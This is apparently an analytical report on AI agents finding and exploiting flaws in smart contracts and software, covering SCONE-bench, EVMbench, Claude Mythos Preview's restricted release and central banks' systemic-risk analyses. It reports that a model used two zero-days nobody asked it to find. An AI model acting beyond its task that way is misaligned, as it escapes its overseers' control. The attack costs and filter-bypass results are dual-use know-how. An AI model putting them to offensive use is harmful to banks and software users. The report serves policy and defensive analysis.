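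The scan would have lost money if the agent had missed either flaw, because even the more valuable one was worth only about $2,500, almost $1,000 less than the total cost. Two finds are also too few to show how often a scan like this would make money. If such flaws turn up at random, the usual 95% interval is about 0.2 to 7 finds per scan. At $1,847 per find, that range runs from a loss of about $3,000 to a profit of nearly $10,000.

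The scan shows that an agent can find and exploit new flaws in live contracts without help, at a cost close to what the flaws are worth. It doesn't show that anyone could make a living this way. The $3,476 covers only the use of the model, not the time needed to build the agent or the risk and expense of laundering the money. Competition would also reduce revenue, because if several thieves scan the same contracts, only the first to exploit a flaw gets the money.

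Several things could raise the profit, though. Xiao and colleagues expect better filtering to spare an attacker many pointless runs. The more valuable flaw would have yielded nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was at stake. Newer models also need less computing. Over four generations of Claude models, the median amount of text a model had to process for a successful exploit fell by 70.2%. If the cost of the whole scan fell by the same share, the same two flaws would have returned a profit of about $2,660. This estimate is rough because most of the money was spent on runs that found nothing.

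An honest researcher would have lost money on the same scan. If owners paid a 10% reward for a reported flaw, the share that Hydration offered its thief, the rewards would have totaled $369, leaving the researcher with a loss of more than $3,100. The researcher would break even only if the average flaw put about $17,400 at risk. Thieves can therefore afford to search small contracts that honest researchers can't, unless someone else pays for the search.

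### Two flaws and nobody to tell

In this case the researchers searched anyway, and then had to find someone to tell. When the developers of the first contract, a token, didn't reply, the team contacted the Security Alliance (SEAL), a volunteer group that handles emergencies in the crypto industry. While they were planning a rescue, the anonymous volunteer recovered the money and returned all of it to its owners.

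The other contract, a service for launching new tokens, had no contact details, and a thief exploited its flaw four days after the agent found it.

Coordinated disclosure breaks down at nearly every step in cases like these. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) contrasts smart contracts with the Linux kernel, where a finder can report a flaw to known maintainers who have an established way of releasing fixes. The owner of a smart contract may use a pseudonym and have no channel for reports, and often can't change the code. A disclosure deadline doesn't help either, because it works by putting pressure on someone who can fix the flaw. Anthropic's current policy brings in an outside coordinator after 30 days without a reply, which would have been too late to help much because the thief needed only four days.

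When nobody can fix a contract, the only option left is to rescue the money. A rescuer has to exploit the flaw exactly as a thief would, then return the money. This takes skill, speed and some confidence that the owners and the police will not mistake the rescue for a theft. The crypto industry has tried to organise this work. Blockworks' *DeFi gets a 'SEAL' team as white hat hackers, auditors join forces* describes how the security researcher known as samczsun, of the investment firm Paradigm, brought hackers and auditors together in 2023, a week after a $70 million theft from the exchange Curve Finance. One aim was to give people who find a dangerous flaw a place to report it quickly.

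SEAL handled more than 1,800 requests for help in 2025 and ran over 125 live emergency responses, according to *Crypto security group SEAL handles surge in exploits in 2025* (Mahasenan, 2026). Volunteers seem unlikely to keep up if agents start finding new flaws for a couple of thousand dollars each, particularly when most of those flaws put only small sums at risk.

### The argument over releasing the benchmark

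Some evidence supports Xiao and colleagues' argument that thieves would build such tools anyway. A press report in the AI Incident Database describes A1, an agent that the academics Arthur Gervais and Liyi Zhou built to write exploits for smart contracts. It ran on models from several companies, including China's DeepSeek and Alibaba. Xiao and colleagues cite A1 as related work, so at least one small team had built such a tool before them.

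*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes a broader version of their other argument, that releasing such tools helps defenders. It argues that defenders need agents that can attack, because those who only look for flaws struggle to predict how an attack will unfold. It adds that withholding such agents would not stop criminals, who can strip the safeguards from a model and build their own.

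*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) raises more doubts about who benefits. An AI model can write a plausible but wrong security report in seconds, while an expert may need hours or days to check it. Attackers can hide new flaws in proposed software fixes for about a thousandth of what it costs to defend against them. The paper also notes that researchers often defend their work on offensive agents by saying the prototypes are too weak to help criminals.

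Even where that defence is true, it does not stay true for long. The software that runs SCONE-bench becomes more dangerous without anyone changing it, because users can run it with each new model. The study's own figures show how much difference a year of new models can make.

Measuring in dollars makes the risk vivid to policymakers, but it also alerts thieves that the work might pay, which is a clear case of an attention hazard. A thief who would ignore a benchmark score might notice that searching a contract costs $1.22.

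Still, the release seems defensible if thieves would soon have had the same tools anyway. It helps defenders only with contracts that have not launched yet or that somebody can still change.

Anthropic released the material in stages. In May 2026, more than five months after the study, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) announced the release of the dataset and testing software in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*.

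Security Boulevard's *Purpose-Built AI Security Agent Detected 92% of DeFi Contracts Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the security company Cecuro tested two agents on 90 contracts that thieves had robbed. Its specialised agent detected 92% of the flaws, compared with 34% for an ordinary coding agent running on the same model. Cecuro released the test cases and the ordinary agent but withheld the specialised one because it considered release too risky. Withholding it presumably also suits the company commercially, but if expertise built around a model can nearly triple its score, that expertise is the part most worth withholding.

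### Later measurements

Several teams have since run similar tests, with results that range from complete failure to complete success.

| Test | Targets | Conditions | Best result at exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench, December 2025 | 34 thefts after March 2025 | 60 minutes, eight tries | 19 of 34, by three models together |
| EVMbench, February 2026 | Flaws from past audits | Newly created test blockchain | 71.0% |
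| Re-evaluation of EVMbench, March 2026 | 22 thefts after mid-February 2026 | Six hours, no hints | None, by any of five agents |
| SCONE-bench update, May 2026 | 12 thefts reported since January 2026 | Eight tries | 12 of 12 |
| CyberChainBench, June 2026 | 200 past thefts | 30 minutes, with the type and location of the flaw supplied | 43.7% of the original thieves' profit |

OpenAI built EVMbench with Paradigm. Unlike SCONE-bench, it also tests whether agents can detect and repair flaws. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on exploitation, up from 33.3% for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. Agents did worse at defence. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* gives the best scores at launch as 45.6% for detection and 41.5% for repair. OpenAI suggests that exploitation suits agents because it has a clear goal, and they keep trying until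 they have taken the money. When looking for flaws, an agent sometimes stops after finding one.

OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, pointed out that most of the flaws in the test came from public reports that the models had probably seen in training. It also checked some of the newer cases and found at least four supposedly serious flaws that nobody could exploit. The benchmark has since shrunk from 120 flaws to 117.

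*Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, by researchers at Zhejiang University and the security company BlockSec, dealt with the training problem by using 22 thefts that happened after all the models had been released. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws, but the five agents that tried to exploit them did not make a profit in any of their 110 attempts. Most spent their time reading code without settling on a plan, or gave up after repeated failures. In these newer cases, exploiting flaws was harder than finding them, the opposite of what EVMbench had suggested.

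Two months later, Cheng and colleagues reported that Claude Mythos Preview had exploited all 12 contracts in an updated SCONE-bench, taking $35 million in simulation. The next-best model took about $20 million. They put the doubling time for recent models at 0.7 months, but with only 12 contracts, this figure is at least as sensitive to a few high-value contracts as the original one. They also give the earlier doubling time as 1.1 months, but it was 1.3 in the original study.

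Part of the gap between none and 12 out of 12 comes from the model, since Mythos Preview was stronger than any model in the March test. It also had eight tries at each contract. The help an agent receives probably matters as well. *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, by Park and Gleason of the investment firm a16z crypto, describes a test of whether an off-the-shelf agent could turn flaws into working exploits. Coinlive reports that the agent, running on GPT-5.4, succeeded in 10% of 20 past price-manipulation cases without help, and in 70% once the researchers gave it structured knowledge drawn from real attacks. A score of zero for an unaided agent is therefore weak evidence that a skilled thief would fail with the same model.

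CyberChainBench also bears on disclosure because it shows that a thief who loses access to a closed model has a cheap substitute. Huang and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, captured 36.6% of the original thieves' profit at $0.37 per case, while Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, captured 42.3% at $4.45.

CyberChainBench's low patching scores also suggest that fixing a contract is harder than it appeared in EVMbench, where one model scored 90.2% when given a hint about the flaw. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped the theft in 98.9% of cases, but in nearly all of them its patch also blocked legitimate users. CyberChainBench replays real past transactions to check for this, which may explain why its scores are so much lower. Only 94 of its 541 cases were suitable for the patching test.

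### How auditors and developers responded

In *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) repeated his long-held view that smart contracts are a bad idea because a human process is a security feature. The October scan supports this, since a bank would have had somebody to answer the email and perhaps stop the payment. But the warning comes too late for the money already in smart contracts, which OpenAI puts at more than $100 billion.

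Auditors have mostly responded by adopting the agents. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* recommends that developers run an agent before launch to catch familiar mistakes, and that audit firms use agents as a first filter before human review. All or nearly all of the agents it tested detected six of the 22 flaws, so a scan would be worth a few dollars. But neither EVMbench nor the re-evaluation penalises false alarms. An agent that reports 20 flaws, of which three are real, may take up more of an auditor's time than it saves.

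Some of the tools have found flaws in real projects. *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) presents Heimdallr, an AI auditor. Its developers tried it on a live lending and trading project holding more than $400 million, where it found four valid medium-severity flaws that a preliminary human review had missed. Elsewhere, the paper describes three critical zero-days in a project of the same size, so it is unclear how serious the flaws were. In three public auditing contests, Heimdallr reported 131 possible flaws, and it finished in the top 4% of one.

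The laboratories have offered some help with the cost. When OpenAI launched EVMbench, it committed $10 million in credits for defensive security work with its models, giving priority to open-source software and critical infrastructure. The credits could offset some of the disadvantage for honest researchers who apply.

None of this does much to protect old contracts. Security experts told DL News that AI had made it cheaper and faster to search through old, poorly maintained contracts, and a veteran developer said that attackers' tools were improving far faster than defenders'. If a contract's developers have moved on, nobody is left to run a scan, and supervisors have no operator to question.

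Huang, Ji and colleagues propose making new contracts harder for agents to read. Their system, DeLLMGuard, keeps the source code public but spreads the running program across several blockchain addresses, so an agent has to work out how the pieces fit together before it can look for flaws. They tested it on 387 vulnerable contracts with three agents. The share of flaws the agents correctly identified fell from 23.5% to 6.6%, and much of the protection remained when the agents had information about how the system worked.

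Better agents may learn to reassemble the pieces, as they have learned much else in this field within months. The method also hinders defenders. A project can give its own auditors a map of the addresses, but independent researchers have to reconstruct it just as a thief would. One such researcher, a volunteer the developers had never heard of, rescued the token's money in October 2025.

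## Claude Mythos Preview: announcing a capability and withholding the model

Anthropic eventually let anyone download SCONE-bench and run it with any model. It faced a harder choice with Claude Mythos Preview, because the model itself was dangerous. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and said the model could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company did not release the model to the public, but let selected defenders use it through Project Glasswing.

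By then Anthropic could no longer keep the model's existence secret. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Signals a New Era in AI-Powered Cybersecurity* (2026), a configuration error at the company had exposed thousands of unpublished files on 26 March. They included a draft announcement in which Anthropic warned of a coming wave of models that would exploit flaws far faster than defenders could respond. Anthropic could still decide how much to explain and who could use the model.

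### What Anthropic published and what it held back

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic named 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and one bank, JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

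Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published the technical evidence the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They had repeated an experiment with already fixed flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training had also asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. Carlini and colleagues had not trained the model for this and think the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

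They described a few patched flaws in full. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The whole search took a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

Carlini and colleagues withheld the details of the unpatched flaws, which made up over 99% of the total. The share was this high partly because Anthropic had been searching for only a few weeks, and outside experts had to check the most serious flaws before the company reported them.

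Carlini and colleagues discussed some unpatched flaws without naming the affected product. One was in the kind of program that cloud providers use to keep their customers' systems apart, which many banks depend on. The model had not produced a working exploit for it. For flaws like this one, they published a hash of a description and promised to release the description itself within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

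Carlini and colleagues argue for withholding the model from general release because a limited release would let defenders repair the most important systems before other companies had similar models. Fuzzers, which are programs that test software with huge numbers of random inputs, now mainly help defenders, although some feared at first that attackers would benefit most. Carlini and colleagues expect AI models to go the same way, but they think attackers could gain first if laboratories release the models carelessly. Anthropic also had no safeguards that it trusted to stop misuse, and it planned to try new ones on a less capable model first.

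### How outsiders tested the model

AISI first tested the model on short exercises. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks, which involve finding and exploiting a weakness in a self-contained system. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

A real attack requires many such steps in sequence, so AISI also tested the model on a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It could not finish Cooling Tower, a second simulation built around industrial equipment.

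AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the corporate attack in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the difference between the two models on the corporate attack could easily be due to chance.

The two versions caused much confusion. Epoch AI notes that Glasswing's partners had the newer one, while some early comparisons used the older one, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Several of the early benchmarks were also too easy to show differences between the models. A supervisor who relied on those comparisons would have underestimated the capability of the model the partners were using.

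AISI's simulations had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say how it would perform against a well-defended one. In finance, the result is therefore more worrying for a small supplier than for a large bank. However, the tests may have understated the model's ability, because it was still improving when it reached AISI's limit on computing.

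Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) built *ExploitGym*, the benchmark on which Mythos Preview exploited 157 of 898 known flaws. The flaws are in ordinary programs, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites, and the core of the Linux operating system. The agent gets a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it, then has two hours to write an exploit that runs unauthorized code. A second AI agent checks whether the exploit used the intended flaw.

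| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's corporate network | 3 of 10 attempts; newer version 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| AISI's Cooling Tower | None; newer version 3 of 10 | None |
| ExploitGym, standard defences off | 157 of 898 flaws | 120 of 898 |
| ExploitGym, standard defences on | 45 | 21 |
| ExploitGym, Linux core only, defences off | 12 of 193 | 22 of 193 |

The 157 successes came from tests with standard defences switched off. When Wang and colleagues switched them on and repeated the successful cases, Mythos Preview still succeeded in 45, which is a better guide to what an attacker would face on an up-to-date machine. On the other hand, some of the 898 flaws can't be exploited in this way. The benchmark's developers told Epoch AI that 60% to 70% probably can, so the 157 successes would be about 27% of the possible total. Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits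 when the researchers extended the limit to six hours, whereas Opus 4.6 had stopped making progress after half an hour.

GPT-5.5 did better on the Linux core, which Wang and colleagues consider the hardest of the three areas. They also found that the two models succeeded on quite different sets of flaws. An attacker with access to both would therefore be more dangerous than either score suggests.

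These results are only partly independent. Anthropic tested its own models, and a Claude agent alone judged whether they had used the right flaw. When checked against human experts, the agent was right in 56 of 58 cases and too generous in the other two. Mythos Preview also had an extra file of instructions, although Cheng and colleagues describe the prompts as identical for all models. These issues are unlikely to explain a jump from 15 exploits to 157, since Anthropic also tested Opus 4.6 and used the same judge.

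A second benchmark, ExploitBench, kept an important browser defence switched on. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built it from 41 patched flaws in the same part of Chrome. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview gained full control of the process in 21 cases. No other model did this in the standard setup.

Later tests were closer to the problem banks face when they delay a patch. In June, Axios reported in *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) that Mythos had turned 18 Firefox security patches into eight working exploits. It had also written Windows exploits for roughly $2,000 each.

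By September OpenAI had a model that scored much higher, with 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen old flaws in training, so it also built a version of ExploitBench from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%. The perfect score on the older flaws probably overstates what Astra can do with a new one. Even so, during the test it discovered and used two zero-days that nobody had asked it to find.

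### How the warning reached the banks

On the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of the largest US banks to the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) lists the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among them. Many were already in Washington for an industry meeting. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan, the only bank Anthropic had named as a partner, could not attend.

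Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, but the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on television. According to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), Hassett said the two officials had gone over the cyber risks to make sure the bankers knew about them. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was systemic risk and was unrelated to the Trump administration's legal fight with Anthropic.

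The bankers probably left with little they could fix that week. None of Anthropic's published examples concerned a financial institution's own systems, and Anthropic was reporting unpatched flaws only to the software's makers. The closest example was an attack on web browsers that let one website read data from another, such as the victim's bank. A bank could still prepare to install many more urgent patches than usual.

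A flaw that Anthropic described in May shows why that preparation mattered. Mythos Preview had found the flaw in wolfSSL, a software component used in billions of devices, and a way to use it to forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. An attacker could have set up a fake bank website that looked genuine to customers. The bank could not have patched the flaw, because it was in somebody else's software.

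Hassett also said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release until US officials had "figured everything out". At the launch, Anthropic gave a different reason, saying that it needed better safeguards first. Both may be true, since the company had been talking to US officials about the model. But the two explanations differ on who would decide when the model was safe to release, and that mattered much more in June, when a US order cut off foreign users.

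Authorities in other countries also responded quickly. The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks on 10 April, and the Bank of England planned a similar meeting with banks and insurers. Finance officials discussed the subject at the IMF's spring meetings that month, and Anthropic agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board. The briefing mattered most to countries whose banks and supervisors had no access to the model. Supervisors issued guidance over the next few months.

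### OpenAI's wider release

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 widely in the same month, with filters to block dangerous cyber work. Security professionals could apply to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which loosened the limits for users whose identity and purpose OpenAI had checked. OpenAI also offered a variant for security work, GPT-5.5-Cyber, although The Decoder said it was unclear how this differed from the ordinary model.

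An attacker first has to get hold of the model under Anthropic's approach, while under OpenAI's the attacker already has it and has to get past the filters. The advantage of OpenAI's approach is that a small bank or a volunteer maintainer can use a strong model for ordinary defensive work without waiting for an invitation.

Wang and colleagues tested the filters by running GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym with OpenAI's default settings. In 88.2% of cases the filters stopped the agent before it used any tools, and in the rest it never got beyond exploring the target. The result is encouraging, but the researchers used ordinary prompts and did not try to trick the filters, as a determined attacker would.

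The release of GPT-5.5 had not caused a catastrophe, and sceptics argued that Anthropic may therefore have been too cautious. A few months without a catastrophe are weak evidence, because the filters may have worked or attackers may have needed more time. GPT-5.5 was also worse at writing exploits than the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners had.

Restrictions on access can fail. *Anthropic's Mythos Preview* (2026), a summary by the professional-services firm SingerLewak, mentions reported unauthorised access to the model through an outside vendor. As of 29 April, Anthropic had not named the vendor or explained what went wrong. If the report is right, somebody Anthropic had not approved gained access to the model within about three weeks of its launch.

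OpenAI kept to its approach as its models improved. It judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its own safety rules, but still released it widely. The public version helps with reviewing and patching code but refuses to write exploits, even to prove that a flaw is real. OpenAI planned to loosen these limits for defenders through Daybreak, its cyber defence programme. Maintainers outside the programme would still be unable to get exploits from the model, even though a working exploit is often the best way to tell a real flaw from a false alarm.

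### From 50 organisations to general access

On 22 May Anthropic published the programme's first results in a post also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The model had also helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

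Repairs to open-source software were already lagging. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws Anthropic had reported, and some had asked the company to slow its reporting.

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It chose many from industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Others were vendors whose software many organisations use. For most of the new members, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

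On 2 June the company still considered a general release unsafe, saying that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model. Yet within days it released Mythos 5, which Epoch AI judged modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks, and the same month it made another model, Fable 5, generally available with safeguards.

In OpenAI's later comparison, Fable 5 scored 28.4% on ExploitGym, while Mythos Preview's 157 exploits amount to 17.5%. The test conditions may have differed, but Fable 5 was probably at least as capable as the model Anthropic had refused to release in April. Users of Fable 5 therefore depended on safeguards that Anthropic had described as unfinished at the start of the month.

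On 6 October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into an expanded Cyber Verification Program. The program has three levels of access, and security teams apply for the one that suits their work. By then the two companies' approaches had become quite similar, with both offering strong models to the public with limits on cyber work and loosening those limits for users they had checked.

### The charge of exaggeration

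Anthropic had a commercial reason to make Mythos Preview sound impressive. Once partners had used up their free credits, they would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. But Anthropic's warning could still be true, and outsiders have now checked much of what the company said.

The claim about exploits has held up well. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Because the intervals overlap, the evidence that Mythos Preview beat the trend is stronger than the evidence that it beat GPT-5.5 by a wide margin.

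People still disagree about whether Mythos Preview was much better at finding software flaws. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the think tank IAPS, treats this as the model's most significant advance, while Epoch AI is less sure. The startup AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is presumably easier than finding it in a large program, so this doesn't show that the small models could have done the same work. But the lead maintainer of curl saw no evidence that Mythos Preview's findings were better than those of earlier tools.

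In 69 ExploitGym cases, Mythos Preview broke into the target through a different flaw from the one it had been given. GPT-5.5 did this in 90 cases. Some of these may have been old flaws that the models remembered, but if most were real discoveries, Mythos Preview's ability to make them was not unusual.

Anthropic's counts of flaws deserve more suspicion than its test results. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that outside experts had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. By late May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 open-source flaws that the model had rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were high or critical. The small early sample had made the model's severity ratings look more accurate than they were. Applying the 62.4% rate to all the flaws the model had rated high or critical still gives nearly 3,900, so Anthropic's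 claim of "thousands" was probably right.

By 22 May, nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed 21,119 of the 23,019 raw findings, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. In November, Anthropic lowered its count of flaws reported to maintainers, explaining in *About this dashboard* (2026) that many of the reports duplicated its own findings. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but maintainers had already spent time on some of those reports.

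The security company VulnCheck complained that at the launch Anthropic claimed to have found thousands of serious flaws but named only one with an entry in the public catalogue. After Anthropic opened its public list of findings, the number of fixed flaws on it stayed at 27 for almost three weeks. Anthropic says it could not name flaws that had no patch. That is a good reason, but outsiders had to take Anthropic's word while banks and governments were deciding how to react. Carlini and colleagues admitted that some of their claims were hard to verify.

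Overall, the charge of exaggeration seems mostly wrong about what the model could do and partly right about how Anthropic presented the numbers.

### Large US firms first

All the partners Anthropic named at the launch were based in the United States, and most were very large. Smaller and foreign banks had reason to complain, because they faced the same future attackers as JPMorgan but could not use the model to search their own software. For the first weeks, the programme's rules also stopped partners from sharing what they found.

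Anthropic's main defence is that the first partners make software that almost everyone uses. When Microsoft or the Linux developers fix a flaw, a small bank in another country gets the patch too. This is a good reason to start with software makers, but it doesn't explain why one bank should be among them, since JPMorgan's work on its private systems mainly protects itself and its customers. Testing the model at one bank first might have been useful if others had quickly learned from it, but the early limits on sharing made that harder.

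Smaller firms could still buy Claude Security, an Anthropic tool that uses the company's public models to scan a customer's code and suggest fixes. Customers patched over 2,100 flaws with it in the first three weeks. They could move faster than open-source maintainers largely because they were fixing their own code. For a bank with a long list of known flaws, a public model may have been nearly as useful as Mythos Preview. A bank without enough staff to install the fixes would gain little from either.

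Admitting everyone at once would have raised the risk of a leak, since each new member is another place the model could leak from. Anthropic gave new members access only after they met security requirements. Small banks may struggle to meet these requirements, so the firms with the weakest defences are likely to be among the last to get help. The June expansion reached more countries, but its list of priority industries did not include finance.

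### Whether the announcement invited imitation

Announcing that a model can do something dangerous may encourage others to build one, which makes the announcement an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

The announcement probably did little to speed up the release of those models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, so it must have done most of the work beforehand. If Carlini and colleagues are right that the ability came from general progress in coding and reasoning, any company trying to build a better programming assistant would have developed the same ability without meaning to. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 followed about five months after the announcement. Anthropic's results may have encouraged its developers somewhat, but they were already competing to build better coding models.

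Criminals are a more serious concern because they can try the announced method with whatever model they have, without training one themselves. Carlini and colleagues described a simple setup in which the main instruction was a single paragraph asking the model to find a flaw. Anthropic was more careful with the tools it and its partners later developed to search large programs quickly, and gave those only to trusted security teams that asked.

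Silence after the March leak would probably not have kept the idea from criminals, because the leaked draft already described what was coming. Banks would have had the draft but no test results to judge it by.

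## How central banks think AI attacks could threaten financial stability

The bankers who met Bessent and Powell in April heard about Claude Mythos Preview in private. Over the summer, central banks and international bodies published their reasons for thinking that such models could threaten the whole financial system as well as the banks that attackers break into. The IMF note by Adrian and colleagues came out in June, and the BIS bulletin by Aldasoro and colleagues and the ESRB report followed in July. At the end of August, the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2026) published a letter from its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20 group of large economies. The note and the bulletin give their authors' views, which may differ from those of the IMF and the BIS.

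### What an attack costs

The argument that AI attacks could threaten financial stability begins with the falling cost of attacks. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that an attack with Mythos Preview would cost $5,000 to $10,000, assuming it uses about 100 million tokens at cloud prices. The range depends on what share of the tokens are output, which costs more than input. At Anthropic's announced prices, 100 million tokens would cost $5,000 if a quarter were output and $10,000 if three-quarters were. An agent that mostly reads, with only 5% output, would cost $3,000.

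The figure of 100 million tokens matches AISI's limit for each attempt at its simulated corporate attack, and the bulletin reproduces AISI's results. If the figure comes from that test, the cost estimate covers one attempt, with no defenders to stop it. At Mythos Preview's original success rate of 3 in 10, each success would cost roughly $17,000 to $33,000.

The $50 to $100 figure for models such as DeepSeek or Grok is much less reliable, because it seems to be just the price of the same number of tokens. The AISI results in the bulletin cover only Anthropic and OpenAI models, so they don't show that a $50 run would come close to finishing.

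In the bulletin's middle estimate, which is more worrying, Aldasoro and colleagues put the cost of other leading models, including GPT-5.5, at about a fifth of Mythos Preview's. GPT-5.5 had the same success rate, so an attacker who got past its filters could have achieved similar results for $1,000 to $2,000 per attempt.

Even these prices may not be lower than the cost of human labour. An expert would need 20 hours for the simulation, which would cost $3,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. The bigger change is that an attacker no longer has to find and recruit the expert, and can run a hundred attempts at once.

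### The incentives of attackers and defenders

Aldasoro and colleagues think the effect on systemic risk depends on who gets the best models and what they stand to gain. States may want to spy or cause disruption, while criminal groups want money. Someone who finds a software flaw can sell it on the black market or report it to the software's maker, sometimes for a reward. They cite a security company's claim that most reward programmes are cutting their payments. If that is right, reporting flaws is becoming less attractive as finding them gets easier.

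The bulletin also argues that costs may favour attackers even if both sides adopt AI equally fast, because a defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. This advantage is weaker after the first break-in. An intruder who has to cross several separate networks to reach the payment system can fail at any of them, and the defender may need to notice only one mistake. Adrian and colleagues therefore put much of their emphasis on limiting how far an intruder can move.

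Shared software also weakens the incentive to look for flaws, because the firm that pays for the search gets only part of the benefit. Suppose 50 banks use the same component, and a $1 million search for flaws would save each bank $100,000 in expected losses. The search would be worth $5 million to the banks together, but no bank would pay for it alone. Aldasoro and colleagues use this reasoning to justify coordinated searches and information sharing.

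### One flaw at many banks

If attacks only became cheaper, individual banks would lose more, but the financial system can usually absorb those losses. The European Systemic Risk Board says the system's stability has relied on attacks rarely succeeding and seldom overlapping. Attacks are more likely to overlap when banks share software and suppliers.

Suppose each of 20 banks has a 1% chance of a serious outage in a given week. If the outages are independent, the chance that five or more banks go down together is about 1 in 730,000. If all the outages come from one shared cloud provider, the chance that all 20 go down together is 1 in 100. Each bank's own risk is 1% in both cases, so a supervisor who checked the banks one at a time would see no difference. Real banks fall in between, since they share some components but configure them differently.

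Supervisors can see only some of these links. EU law requires most financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, but the ESRB warns that the registers may miss the suppliers' own suppliers and open-source components.

The hardest services to replace are financial market infrastructures, the systems that transfer money between banks and complete trades. A customer whose bank is down may have an account elsewhere, but banks have few alternatives to the main payment system. Adrian and colleagues cite outages in the Bank of England's payment system in 2023 and the European Central Bank's in February 2025 as evidence that technical problems can spread into core markets. Neither outage involved an attacker, and both ended within a day, so they provide little evidence about the effects of a week-long outage.

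### A worked scenario

In the most severe of the ESRB's three hypothetical scenarios, a hostile state obtains a frontier model and uses it to find flaws in the EU's payment, clearing and settlement systems and gain a hidden foothold in them. Intelligence agencies had expected the state to attack the defence industry, energy companies and water plants instead. The systems' operators detect some of the intrusions but miss the more sophisticated ones. EU institutions have no comparable model and no common system for sharing signs of these attacks.

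The state then fears exposure and attacks earlier than planned. At the same time, it spreads false information to frighten the public and leaks the model so that criminals and activists can join in. The operators' backup arrangements cannot cope with so many failures at once.

A hypothetical example, not taken from the ESRB, shows how an outage can cause a cash shortage within hours. Suppose a bank owes €11 billion during the day, expects €10 billion from other banks and holds €3 billion in cash. Normally it needs only €1 billion of that cash. If the attacks stop half of the incoming payments while the bank's own payments remain due, it is €3 billion short and may have to borrow that amount by the evening, even if it is solvent.

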